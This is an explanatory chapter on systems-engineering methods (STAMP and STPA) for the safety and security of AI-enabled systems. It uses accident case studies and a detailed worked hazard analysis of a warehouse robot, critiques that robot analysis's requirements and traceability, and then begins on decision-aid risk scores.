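# Systems engineering for the safety and security of AI-enabled systems

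## Why safety and security are properties of the whole system

An AI-enabled system is a machine, service or organisation that combines one or more learned models with other software, hardware, people and procedures. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. In a car with driver assistance, the system includes the model that interprets the camera images, the brakes, the driver, the manual, the manufacturer's staff who review crashes and the regulator who can order a recall. Systems engineering is the discipline of designing such systems as wholes. Its practitioners treat safety and security as properties of the whole system because parts that each work as intended can still cause harm in combination.

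In a hypothetical hospital that receives several hundred referral letters a day, a learned model gives each letter an urgency score from 0 to 100. Its specification requires it to rank typed letters correctly in 97 percent of cases, and to return a score of 0 with an "unreadable" flag when a scan is too poor to score. The queue software sorts the letters by score, highest first, as its specification requires. A nurse works down from the top until the day's appointments run out, as the hospital has instructed her. One morning a faxed, handwritten letter about a suspected tumour arrives, and the model returns 0 and sets the flag. The queue software has no field for the flag, so the letter drops to the bottom. New letters go above it every day, and nobody reads it for five weeks.

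The patient was harmed even though the model, the queue software and the nurse all met their specifications. Raising the model's accuracy on typed letters to 99 percent would not have prevented this.

### Reliability and safety

In her 2004 journal article *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often confuse. Reliability is the probability that a part keeps meeting its specification for a given time in given conditions. An engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve on a test bench, but can't determine whether the valve is safe without knowing what it connects to.

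Her example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control as it was if any fault occurred in the plant. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer followed those instructions. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air. No component had failed, and a second computer with the same instructions would have left the valves in the same positions.

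A system can also be safe when one of its components is unreliable. If the hospital's model crashed every Monday and nurses read that day's letters by hand, patients would still be safe.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that stakeholders will not accept, from an injury to a leak of sensitive information. It defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. A plant that releases toxic gas while the wind is blowing away from the town has still entered a hazard, because its designers can control the release but not the wind. The handbook defines a safety constraint as a condition the system must meet to stay out of the hazard. Analysts usually write the constraint by stating the opposite of the hazard.

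In the hospital, the loss is an illness that gets worse because of avoidable delay. The hazard is an urgent letter that waits unread for more than, say, two working days. The constraint is that a person must read every letter within that time. Nobody had written this constraint down, so nobody had the job of enforcing it.

### The control loop

In Leveson's account, constraints are enforced by control, a concept she takes from control engineering. A controller is a person, team, program or model that directs some process. It issues a control action, which is a command or decision, and an actuator (a motor, a valve, a clerk who posts a letter) carries it out. The process changes in response to the action and to outside disturbances. Sensors or reports then return feedback about the new state. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is the set of assumptions it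 uses about the process, and a decision rule picks the next action from that model. Process models range in size from a thermostat's, with one or two variables, to the very large one needed for air traffic control.

Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The hospital's nurse appears to have all four, but her model of the process is wrong because she assumes the queue on her screen shows every letter in order of urgency.

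The loop can go wrong in four places.

The decision rule may be wrong. The reactor's computer had a correct signal about the gearbox but applied a rule that was dangerous at that moment. A sound rule can also become a bad one when the process it applies to changes. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4's inertial reference software but flew a different trajectory.

The process model may be wrong. Leveson's lecture slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, follow an Airbus landing at Warsaw through the control loop. The software was designed to block reverse thrust in flight, a sensible protection. On a wet runway the wheels hydroplaned, the signals that should have confirmed the landing did not appear, and the software still treated the aircraft as airborne. The pilots knew they had landed and commanded reverse thrust, but the software blocked it and the aircraft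 ran off the end of the runway. In her 2004 article, Leveson says this kind of mismatch between the process model and the real process is the most frequent source of accidents in which components interact badly.

Feedback may be missing, false or late. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and their panel indicated that it had. The designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved.

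Lastly, a correct command may never take effect. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery malfunction in 2013. The environmental control system should have opened valves to carry smoke away from the cabin, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system, so the valves did not move.

Most real systems have several controllers, which adds the problem of coordination. In a study of the steel industry that Leveson cites, Jacques Leplat found that 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened where two or more parties worked on the same thing, although such shared work was only a small part of the activity.

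### Operators, managers and regulators

The same loop describes people and institutions. An operator who supervises an automatic controller is also a controller, and needs a model of the physical process and a model of how the automation behaves. Managers direct operators through training, instructions and staffing, and learn the results from incident reports and audits. Regulators direct companies through rules, certification and penalties, and learn the results from inspections. Each level sets constraints on the level below and needs feedback from it to find out whether those constraints hold. The upper loops are slow. A standard can take years to change, so it may lag behind the technology it governs.

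*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, that involved every level of the system. Operators restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and gas built up. An automatic device then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it.

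Management had not trained these operators for start-ups. Operators without the necessary experience had written the work instructions, and no safety engineer had reviewed them. The catalyst's composition had changed since tests showed it to be harmless, and nobody had repeated the tests. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on file. Leveson worked from the official accident report, which gives no reasons for some of the decisions, so her account of management is partly conjecture, as she admits. The physical sequence of events is clear enough, and the protective devices worked as designed.

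### Perrow, Rasmussen and STAMP

The idea comes mainly from two works. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the Three Mile Island accident. He argued that accidents are inevitable, however good the management, in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. He called these system accidents, and thought society should radically redesign or abandon some technologies. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described the levels that manage risk, from legislators through managers and work planners to system operators, and the pressures they face from fast technological change and competition. He proposed treating all these levels together as a control problem.

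Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) extends the control view, which Rasmussen had applied mainly to operations, to the machine itself and its development. In STAMP, a loss occurs because the control structure, meaning all the control loops together, did not enforce a safety constraint. Broken parts still count as causes, as do design errors, confused operators and bad management. STAMP models why accidents happen but includes no procedure for finding hazards, so other methods apply it for that purpose.

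Leveson and Perrow disagree about how much engineers can do to prevent system accidents. Leveson argues that these accidents are not inevitable if they result from unsafe interactions that designers can constrain. Her early evidence was modest. She and her colleagues applied STAMP informally to a few past accidents, including the friendly-fire loss of two US Army helicopters over Iraq and the contamination of a Canadian town's water, and judged their own models more complete than the official lists of causes. This suggests that STAMP is useful for analysing past accidents, but it doesn't show how many interactions a designer can foresee.

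### What a learned model changes

Ordinary software already causes losses even when it works as intended. The remedy is laborious but clear. Engineers find the missing constraint, write it into the code and check that the code obeys it. In the reactor, the missing constraint was that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve.

A learned model has no line of code that enforces a safety constraint. Roel Dobbe (2022), in the handbook chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that training makes bad outputs less likely but does not rule them out. Training also combines many different dangerous situations into a single score without specifying any of them. The software or people around the model therefore have to enforce the constraint.

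The model's behaviour can also shift with its data. Dobbe gives the example of predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Police make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily, those arrests become training data, and the next version of the model sends police back to the same neighbourhoods. The data therefore reflect earlier police activity as well as crime. Developers can correct the model's outputs for bias and still miss the problem, because the bias enters through the patrols.

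The supervisor may also have no way to tell when the model is wrong. A score of 12 looks the same on the nurse's screen whether the model read the letter properly or misread it. Leveson reported in 2004 that surveys had found many operators did not understand how even conventional automation worked. In her 2026 paper, she adds, in one sentence and without data, that AI in process control will make the operators' difficulties worse. Calling the model advisory does not help much, because on her analysis software that only informs a human decision still controls the process indirectly, and its errors can still lead to accidents.

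### One framework for safety and security

The definitions above don't depend on intent, so they cover security as well as safety. A stolen patient file is a loss in the same sense as an injury, and a security constraint ("only treating staff can open a patient's file") has the same form as a safety constraint. In the hospital, an urgent letter might sit at the bottom of the queue because the software dropped a flag or because an intruder lowered the letter's score. Either way, control over a constraint is lost and the nurse's process model is wrong, but the rule that a person reads every letter within two days limits the damage.

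Intent still matters, because an attacker looks for the worst moment to act and tries something else when a defence holds, whereas faults in a gearbox sensor are not timed or adapted to do harm. The frequency of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to the next one. Intent affects which causes an analyst must imagine much more than it affects what the system has to prevent.

A practical reason to treat safety and security together is that their measures interfere with each other. Farahmand (2023), in *A System Engineering Approach to AI Security and Safety*, argues that engineers can no longer examine the two piece by piece and add up the results. Leveson and Thomas give an example from Washington state, where a car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as designed, but it disabled cars being carried on ferries,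 and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

### Dobbe's case for AI

Dobbe argues that people working on AI harms have not yet learned these lessons. He writes that AI safety research has concentrated on the model's objective, data and parameters. He defines an AI system more broadly, as technical components, human agents and institutions, and says that safety can only come from control across all of them.

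One of Dobbe's cases is the death of a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, was on, and the car did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. US accident investigators found that the control system could not identify a crossing truck and that its designers had never intended it to. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe draws two candidate constraints from this. The first is that the system must keep the driver engaged. The second is that either the vision system must detect such predictable situations or the car must restrict its use to places where its errors cannot create a hazard.

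His other main case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. Many fell deep into debt and some lost their homes. Dobbe applies the four conditions for control to this case. The system shaped decisions about families (action) from illegitimate inputs (observation). It did not account for the effects of a false accusation on a household (model), and it had no safeguard against false accusations (goal). He argues that if the designers had included those effects in the process model, they would have seen the hazard and provided for appeal and due process.

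That last step is a claim about what would have happened, and Dobbe has no case in which a hazard analysis done beforehand prevented such a harm. Model quality still matters in his examples, since better vision might have saved the Tesla driver. But the examples do show that a test of the model alone would measure little of what the investigators found or of the families' injuries. Dobbe expects constraints and process models to be hard to write for systems this flexible. He also warns that whoever draws the model of a system exercises power over the people in it, so those at risk should take part. He adds that the analysis may sometimes show that using AI was a bad idea to begin with.

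### The order of work

The engineering starts with a hazard analysis. In STPA, which applies STAMP to systems not yet in use, analysts identify losses and hazards, model the control structure, and then look for unsafe control actions and their causes. A warehouse robot is an easy first example because its hazards are physical. Decision aids and language-model agents need more careful analysis. Analysts then add deliberate attacks to the causes and compare STPA with older methods. Once the hazards are known, designers can decide how the system should respond to a failure while it runs and what part people can realistically play in overseeing it. When the system is in operation, engineers can learn from incidents, which often have causes in the organisation that built or deployed it. Engineers judge late in the process whether the system is assured, and they still dispute whether to assure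 the AI or its use. The amount of evidence for the methods themselves varies from one method to the next.

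## How to carry out a hazard analysis, with a warehouse robot as the example

STPA has four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and work out the loss scenarios that could produce them. They then turn the results into design requirements. The order isn't strict, because a later step often exposes a gap in an earlier one.

STPA has had its own standard since March 2025, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), also called J3307. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025), written by the chair of the group that developed it, reports that people from more than 47 companies worked on it over five years. J3307 specifies what an analysis must contain, setting out the objective, the activities and the documents analysts have to produce for each part of each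 step. A companion document, J3187, explains how to do the analysis.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies all four steps to a warehouse robot at Amazon Robotics. The robot carries stock between storage and picking stations at up to 2 metres per second, day and night, among pickers, maintenance workers and supervisors. A laser scanner measures distances in every direction 30 times a second, and a depth camera faces forward. A learned model combines their data into a "world state", an estimate of where the robot, the people and the objects are. A path planner and a motion controller act on that estimate. The operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the robot is meant to work, is an indoor warehouse with lighting of 1,000 to 10,000 lux and at most 40 robots in a zone.

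Negri presents this as a proposed framework still in development. Its figures are design assumptions and targets. In March 2026 the analysis and simulation were under way, but Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with 10 robots or the six-month field trial with 120.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas suggest identifying the losses by listing the stakeholders, writing down what each one values, and turning each value into a loss. Negri lists three losses: a robot injures or kills a worker, the building or equipment is damaged, or the robots fail in their mission or stand idle. A loss should not mention a component or a cause, because a loss such as "injury from brake failure" would leave out every injury in which the brakes worked.

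Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. The handbook recommends including the parts that the designers can at least partly control. This choice affects which hazards the analysts look for. An opinion article, EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, describes a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018 during normal operation. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. An analysis limited to the robot's body and software has no hazard that covers this accident, and Negri's analysis has none either. An analysis that includes the load would have a hazard such as "the robot releases a dangerous substance from its cargo".

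The analyst also chooses how many robots to include within the system boundary. *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, by Berger, Buysse and colleagues, analyses factory scenarios with different numbers of robots, with and without a human operator. Negri draws the boundary around one robot and its operator, although three of his nine loss scenarios depend on other robots nearby.

He identifies three hazards and gives each one a constraint:

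- **H-1:** the robot touches a worker or is in close proximity to one. It must stay farther than its braking distance from any person at all times.
- **H-2:** the robot moves at speed near people. It must go no faster than 1.0 m/s within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 metre.
- **H-3:** the robot is in a restricted zone or unable to move. It must never enter or stay in such a zone, and must always be able to move in normal operation.

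Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard must be a state the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, since aircraft are meant to fly. H-1 has a similar weakness, because people and robots in this workspace have to work close together. The constraint derived from H-1 is more precise than H-1 itself. H-3 combines two states whose remedies conflict, because an emergency stop keeps a robot out of a restricted zone but also leaves it unable to move. Listing the two states as separate hazards would make that conflict visible.

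Beginners often list causes as hazards. In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed a tool at the Aerospace Corporation that searches managers' weekly reports for risks affecting several customers. The hazards they list include managers leaving bad news out of a report and malware hidden in an open-source model. Both are causes of the actual hazard, which is that the company doesn't know about a serious risk. An analyst who starts from that hazard is more likely to find its other causes.

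According to the handbook, analysts should also group hazards once they have more than about seven to ten, and should avoid the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, since the description is supposed to define what is unsafe. For mobile robots, they can start from the list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023).

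A constraint can also specify what must happen once the hazard has occurred. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) gives both kinds of constraint for an online service at Google. The service must be reachable, and if it is not, the incident team must be told. Negri's constraints are all preventive. A second set might require a robot that touches a person to stop pushing and alert someone.

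### How far the robot travels before it stops

The constraint on H-1 depends on a distance that engineers can calculate:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the delay between a person coming too close and the brakes taking effect, and a is the deceleration. The robot travels a distance vt during the delay. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds a distance of v²/(2a).

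In one of Negri's scenarios, the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds when too many robots share a zone. At 2 m/s, the robot travels 0.044 metres in 22 milliseconds and 0.36 metres in 180, so the extra delay makes it travel about 0.32 metres further before it starts braking.

Negri gives no figure for deceleration. If it were 2 m/s², braking would take 1 metre, and the total stopping distance would be 1.04 metres with the short delay and 1.36 metres with the long one. If a person were standing 1.1 metres away when the delay began, the robot would stop about 6 centimetres from them with the short delay. With the long one, it would hit them at about 1 m/s, half its original speed. Halving the initial speed helps a lot, because it halves the distance travelled during the delay and quarters the braking distance. At 1 m/s, the robot would stop within 0.43 metres even with the long delay.

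The calculation also reveals two problems in the constraint. Engineers often use "braking distance" to mean only the second term, which excludes the delay, so the constraint should refer to the full stopping distance. The formula assumes the person stands still. With the long delay, a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 1.18 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s would cover nearly 1.8 metres in that time.

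### Step 2: the control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of controllers and processes, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Negri's diagram has three levels. The human operator, at the top, sends missions, operating limits and configuration, and receives periodic logs. The navigation controller, in the middle, contains the perception model, the path planner, the motion controller and local safety logic that can only let the robot run or trigger an emergency stop. The physical robot, at the bottom, receives actuator commands and returns sensor data.

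Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few large boxes and splitting them only when the analysis needs more detail. An analyst can first draw three pilots as one box labeled "flight crew", and a command that passes through a console, a satellite and a radio as one arrow. The labels still have to be specific, because an analyst can ask what happens if "wheel speed" is wrong but can do little with an arrow marked "status".

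Analysts work out which feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. The robot's motion controller is responsible for slowing down near people, so it needs an estimate of the distance to the nearest person and an indication of whether that estimate is reliable. The sensors and the model supply the estimate, but nothing in the basic design indicates its reliability, because no component detects inputs unlike the training data or a gradual loss of accuracy. The operator also lacks this feedback, because the logs contain no live information about how well the model is performing. An analyst can find both gaps from the diagram alone, before considering any accident.

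An arrow in the diagram means that the designers have provided a way to send a command. The command may still fail to arrive, or the receiver may not obey it, and analysts who assume otherwise will miss these scenarios. The diagram also does not show where things are. In one of Negri's scenarios, a second robot passes in front of the first and blocks its laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, about two scans, while a person steps into the blind spot. A diagram of commands and feedback for one robot would not show this, so analysts also need a floor plan.

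It can be hard to decide what counts as a controller. Negri treats the perception model as one and its world-state updates as control actions. The handbook defines control as making decisions towards a goal, usually with authority over whatever is below. The perception model only informs the motion controller and has no authority over it, so its updates are better classed as feedback. Leveson and Thomas say such mistakes rarely change the final result, since the fourth step examines late and faulty feedback anyway. Here the mistake leads to some double counting, because Negri lists a confident misclassification as a separate unsafe control action, when it is a reason the motion controller might fail to stop.

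### Step 3: unsafe control actions

Analysts now take each command in the diagram and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action:

- The controller does not give a command that is needed for safety.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard, which includes a command of the wrong size or in the wrong direction.
- The controller gives a safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
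- A continuous command, such as steady braking, stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas say these four types are provably complete. The proof covers the ways a command can go wrong but not the contexts, which analysts still have to identify.

A full entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. For example, "the motion controller does not provide the stop command while a person is within stopping distance [H-1]". Designers leave out commands that would be dangerous in every situation, so the entry has to state the context that makes a command dangerous.

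Negri's nine entries, slightly reworded, are these:

| No. | Controller and command | Type | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motion controller: stop | Not provided | Person within braking distance; gap in world state or unfamiliar input | H-1 |
| 2 | Motion controller: stop | Too late | Person within braking distance; delay of 150 ms from fleet overload | H-1 |
| 3 | Motion controller: stop | Applied too long | Nobody present; model misclassifies an object | H-3 |
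| 4 | Motion controller: resume | Too soon | Person still 0.8 m away; model's confidence has recovered | H-2, then H-1 |
| 5 | Motion controller: slow down | Not provided | Person within 2 m; no speed rule for proximity | H-2 |
| 6 | Motion controller: slow down | Wrong timing or order | Person within 2 m; robot slows to 1.5 m/s instead of 1.0 | H-2 |
| 7 | Path planner: reroute | Not provided | Path enters a restricted zone; map out of date | H-3 |
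| 8 | Perception model: update world state | Too late | Position estimate wrong by more than 0.2 m | H-1 |
| 9 | Perception model: update world state | Provided | Unfamiliar input; confident but wrong classification | H-1 |

Several of these contexts contain a cause, which the handbook advises against. The first entry attributes the missing stop to a gap in the world state or an unfamiliar input, and the fifth attributes the missing slowdown to a missing rule. The context should give the actual situation ("a person is within 2 metres"), and the causes belong in step 4. If the entry already names a cause, analysts tend to look only for that one, and any requirement they derive from it will be equally narrow.

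The sixth entry is misclassified as "wrong timing". The robot slows down at the right moment but by too little, so the command is the wrong size. The incorrect label could lead an engineer to try to fix the problem with a faster processor.

The gaps in the list matter more than how its entries are labelled. All nine entries concern the motion controller, the path planner or the perception model. None covers the human operator or the local safety logic, though both are controllers in Negri's diagram. The operator could, for example, send 50 robots into a zone meant for 40, or fail to halt the robots in a zone after reports of near misses. People's control actions can be unsafe in the same four ways as software's, and Leveson and Thomas analyse both with the same table.

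An entry belongs in the analysis even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may also fail. An entry that matches no hazard usually means that a hazard is missing from the list. In their tutorial, Thomas and colleagues give an example from Google, where engineers can roll back a faulty software release to the previous version. One unsafe control action was rolling back a release that was causing no harm. This matched none of the four hazards on the list, so they added a fifth, that the service cannot keep to its release schedule.

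Analysts reverse each finished entry to get a constraint on its controller. For example, the motion controller must provide the stop command whenever a person is within stopping distance.

### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, analysts explain how each unsafe control action could come about. They also look for cases in which the controller gives the right command and the hazard occurs anyway. The second group can be as large as the first. Crombie and Byrne counted 69 scenarios that led to unsafe control actions and 86 that did not. (Their subtotals for the first group add up to 83, but the second is larger either way.)

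The handbook has analysts work backwards from the unsafe control action through a list of possible causes. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, proposes a more structured way, with four broad classes that analysts fill in first and refine later. For a robot that fails to stop for a person, they would be:

- **Controller:** the world state correctly shows the person, and the motion controller still gives no stop command.
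- **Feedback:** the person is there, but the world state does not show it.
- **Control path:** the motion controller gives the stop command, but the brakes do not receive it.
- **Process:** the brakes receive the command, but the robot does not stop in time, perhaps because the floor is wet.

For each class, analysts ask what could cause it if something failed, and then if nothing failed. They add detail only where they can't yet find a solution. If a change to the design removes a whole class, they don't have to list the 20 ways it could have happened. Thomas, who invented the new approach, reports from his own observations that in eight years of trials it always revealed causes that analysts had previously overlooked. He also says it has more rules and takes longer to learn, and that he can't tell whether it takes longer to carry out.

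Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to write a list of factors, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", instead of a scenario. A list hides how factors combine and reduces the analysis to the single failures that FMEA already covers. A scenario such as "the controller did not receive the signal" is also incomplete without an explanation of why the signal was not received.

A hazard analysis can be quick. Thomas and colleagues report that Google engineers spent 26 hours analyzing a design that was already approved and ready to ship, and found seven critical flaws.

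### Scenarios in which nothing breaks

Negri selects nine scenarios for his slides. Some involve a fault or wear: the laser scanner's signal gradually weakens, a motion sensor drifts over a four-hour run, or radio interference blocks an emergency stop. In others, every part works as designed.

In one of these, workers come in wearing yellow vests. The training data contained too few people in such vests, so the model misclassifies the workers with high confidence. The motion controller receives a world state with no person in it and responds correctly to that input by carrying on. Of the four classes above, this is a feedback problem, and inspecting the motion controller would not reveal it.

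Road tests suggest that the scenario is realistic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 car models with automatic pedestrian braking towards a dummy at 25 mph in the dark. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at any level of lighting when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one. The researchers don't know why the strips caused trouble. AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) reports that such systems now avoid 60 percent of night-time collisions, up from zero in 2019, but that high-visibility clothing can interfere with them. Cars at night and robots in a lit warehouse have different sensors and surroundings, so these tests don't show how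 often Amazon's robots would miss a vest. They do show that clothing meant to protect people can put them at greater risk, and that the effect varies between products.

In another scenario, the warehouse changes its lamps from a warm 4000 kelvin to a cooler 5500, and over three months the model's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 percent. The error rate therefore more than quadruples, from 1.8 to 8.3 percent, but no alarm sounds because nothing monitors accuracy. The new lamps also comply with the operational design domain, which limits brightness and allows both fluorescent and LED lamps but sets no limit on colour. More light does not always improve performance either. In the IIHS tests, the Honda shed 95 percent of its speed for a dummy in white clothing at 10 lux, but only 62 percent at 20 lux.

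In a third scenario, a manager increases the number of robots in a zone to 50, although the system was designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. Each robot works, but the stop command arrives too late, which adds the 0.32 metres of travel calculated above. The specification is also inconsistent with the design. Its operational design domain permits 40 robots, twice the number in the design, so a zone with 35 would be within its stated limits but outside what the engineers planned for.

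This scenario is unfinished by the handbook's standard, because each robot has its own onboard processor and Negri does not explain why more robots should slow each one down. The model may have more moving objects to track, or the robots may compete for a radio channel, and those causes need different remedies. A related scenario gives a clearer cause. With 15 people and 8 robots in view, small delays in several components add up to 116 milliseconds, although each component is within its own specification.

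### Testing the requirements

Negri uses the scenarios to derive eight requirements, each with an acceptance test. He then uses the requirements to design a runtime supervisor, an added component that monitors the model and can slow or stop the robot.

| No. | Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the stop command within 100 ms of detecting a person inside braking distance | 95% within 100 ms, all within 150 ms |
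| 2 | Detect hazards throughout the operational design domain | At least 98% over 50,000 scenarios |
| 3 | Slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds of unfamiliar input, drift or sensor degradation | Every injected fault leads to a slowdown |
| 4 | Keep detecting people when one type of sensor fails | At least 99% of such scenarios |
| 5 | Intervene effectively and create no new hazards | At least 95% successful, new hazards under 2% |
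| 6 | Acknowledge safety commands within 10 ms, resending up to three times | All delivered within 50 ms |
| 7 | Keep the position estimate within 0.2 m at all times | 99th percentile of error below 0.2 m |
| 8 | Show the operator live safety measures and investigate a fall of over 5% within 24 hours | Every event documented |

It helps to compare each test with the constraint it is meant to enforce. The robot must stay beyond its braking distance from people "at all times", but a 98 percent detection target over 50,000 scenarios allows 1,000 misses, so a model could pass while violating the constraint 1,000 times. A miss doesn't always lead to a collision, because the model may detect the person a moment later or the person may step aside. But meeting the target doesn't by itself ensure that the robot meets the constraint. The target also doesn't limit how the misses are distributed. All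 1,000 could involve people in yellow vests, who would then have far less protection than the average worker.

More testing doesn't fully solve this. If a model detected every person in 50,000 test scenarios, engineers could say with 95 percent confidence that its true miss rate was below about 6 in 100,000 (3 divided by 50,000), but only if the scenarios were independent and resembled the real warehouse. The constraint therefore also needs measures that work when detection fails, such as lower speeds or barriers between robots and people.

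The first requirement has a different flaw, because it measures delay from the moment the model detects the person. It excludes any delay before detection, and it doesn't apply at all if the model never detects the person. A robot could therefore meet the requirement and still stop too late. The limit is also inconsistent with the rest of the analysis, since a delay of 150 milliseconds is too late under the second unsafe control action but passes the test. Engineers could fix both problems by measuring from the moment the person enters the stopping distance and deriving the limit from the formula.

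The third requirement allows the robot two seconds to slow down after the input becomes unfamiliar. In that time, it could travel almost 4 metres at full speed, when the model would be least reliable.

Two of the tests are looser than their requirements. The fifth requirement allows no new hazards, but its test allows them in up to 2 percent of interventions. The seventh applies "at all times", but its test excludes the worst 1 percent of errors. If those errors were spread evenly over 24 hours, the robot's position could be wrong by more than 0.2 metres for about 14 minutes.

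Comparing the requirements with each other also helps. The robot must detect people in 99 percent of scenarios when a sensor has failed but in only 98 percent of all scenarios, so a broken robot would have a stricter target than a working one. A robot without its laser scanner would struggle to meet that target, because its camera faces forward and it can't detect people behind it.

Analysts can also run a scenario through the requirements to see when anyone would respond. Suppose the operator monitors accuracy, and after the lighting change it falls steadily from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over 90 days. It drops below 98 percent after about 3 days, but takes about 69 days to fall by 5 percentage points, enough to require an investigation. Until then, safety would depend on the drift detector in the third requirement detecting the change on its own.

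### Checking traceability

Every item in an STPA should link to the items it came from. A requirement links to a scenario, the scenario to an unsafe control action, the unsafe control action to a hazard, and the hazard to a loss. An engineer who wants to change a requirement can follow these links to see which losses it is meant to prevent. Analysts check the links in both directions, tracing each loss down to a requirement and each requirement back up to a loss. They also check that tables recording the same link agree.

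Negri's slides contain an inconsistency of this kind. The table of unsafe control actions links numbers 8 and 9, the two that involve the perception model, to hazard H-1, a robot too close to a worker. The traceability matrix later in the slides links both to H-3, a robot in a restricted zone or unable to move. The matrix also lists two requirements under H-3 alone, one for an accurate position estimate and one to keep detecting people when a sensor fails. These requirements protect people from being hit, but an engineer who relied on the matrix could conclude that they only keep robots out of restricted zones, and might relax them in a warehouse that has none.

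The scenario in which radio interference blocks an emergency stop has a similar problem. The slides list it under unsafe control action 7, in which the path planner fails to reroute, but it has nothing to do with routes. The stop command is correct but never arrives, so the scenario needs no unsafe control action. The requirement that addresses it, to acknowledge and resend commands, refers to unsafe control actions 1 and 2, so someone who traced that requirement upwards would not reach the scenario that explains it.

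The chain down from number 7 has a larger gap. The path planner sends the robot into a restricted zone because its map is out of date. The only requirement meant to address this is the eighth, which gives the operator live measures and 24 hours to start an investigation. No requirement obliges anyone to keep the map current, or the robot to stop when it can't confirm where the restricted zones are.

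These are workshop slides about unfinished work, and Amazon's internal records may be more consistent. Mismatches like the one between H-1 and H-3 arise easily when people maintain several tables by hand. Crombie and Byrne did a second analysis, of a system that finds faint objects in infrared images, in which they kept everything in one modelling tool and generated the tables from it. They found this easy to maintain. Such a tool stores each link once, so the link is the same in every table. It can also flag an unsafe control action that has no requirement, but it would not have flagged number 7, which has a requirement listed. A person has to read that requirement and judge whether it would have kept the robot out of the zone.

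## How to analyse decision aids and language-model agents

Analysts can examine a risk score, a fraud flag or an email assistant with the same four steps as a warehouse robot, but the inputs differ. Losses include rights, income and privacy as well as injury, and the process under control may be a patient's treatment or a set of files. Feedback is also harder to get. When a robot hits a worker, there is an accident report, but someone who wrongly loses a benefit may stop applying, and the office's records then show one fewer claim but not the mistake. Designers have to create the missing feedback, for instance by phoning a random sample of the people the office turned down.

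### Risk scores for prescription drugs

Every US state has a programme that monitors prescriptions for drugs that people can misuse, such as opioid painkillers. In many of these programmes, a learned model gives each patient a risk score, which doctors and pharmacists consult when they write or fill a prescription. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues counted 27 such programmes and applied STPA to a hypothetical version of one. Their team had five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to a real scoring system, so they worked from user manuals, legal documents and published attempts to rebuild the models.

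The analysis began with more than 30 losses and merged them into five: death, injury or disability; unequal benefit or harm between groups; social or economic injury; worse healthcare; and pressure on patients to turn to crime or unsafe treatment. Its 11 hazards include a score that is wrongly high or low, a leaked score, a doctor who prescribes too little and a patient whom doctors have abandoned. They also include "Problematic/biased data", although this is a cause of wrong scores rather than a hazard itself.

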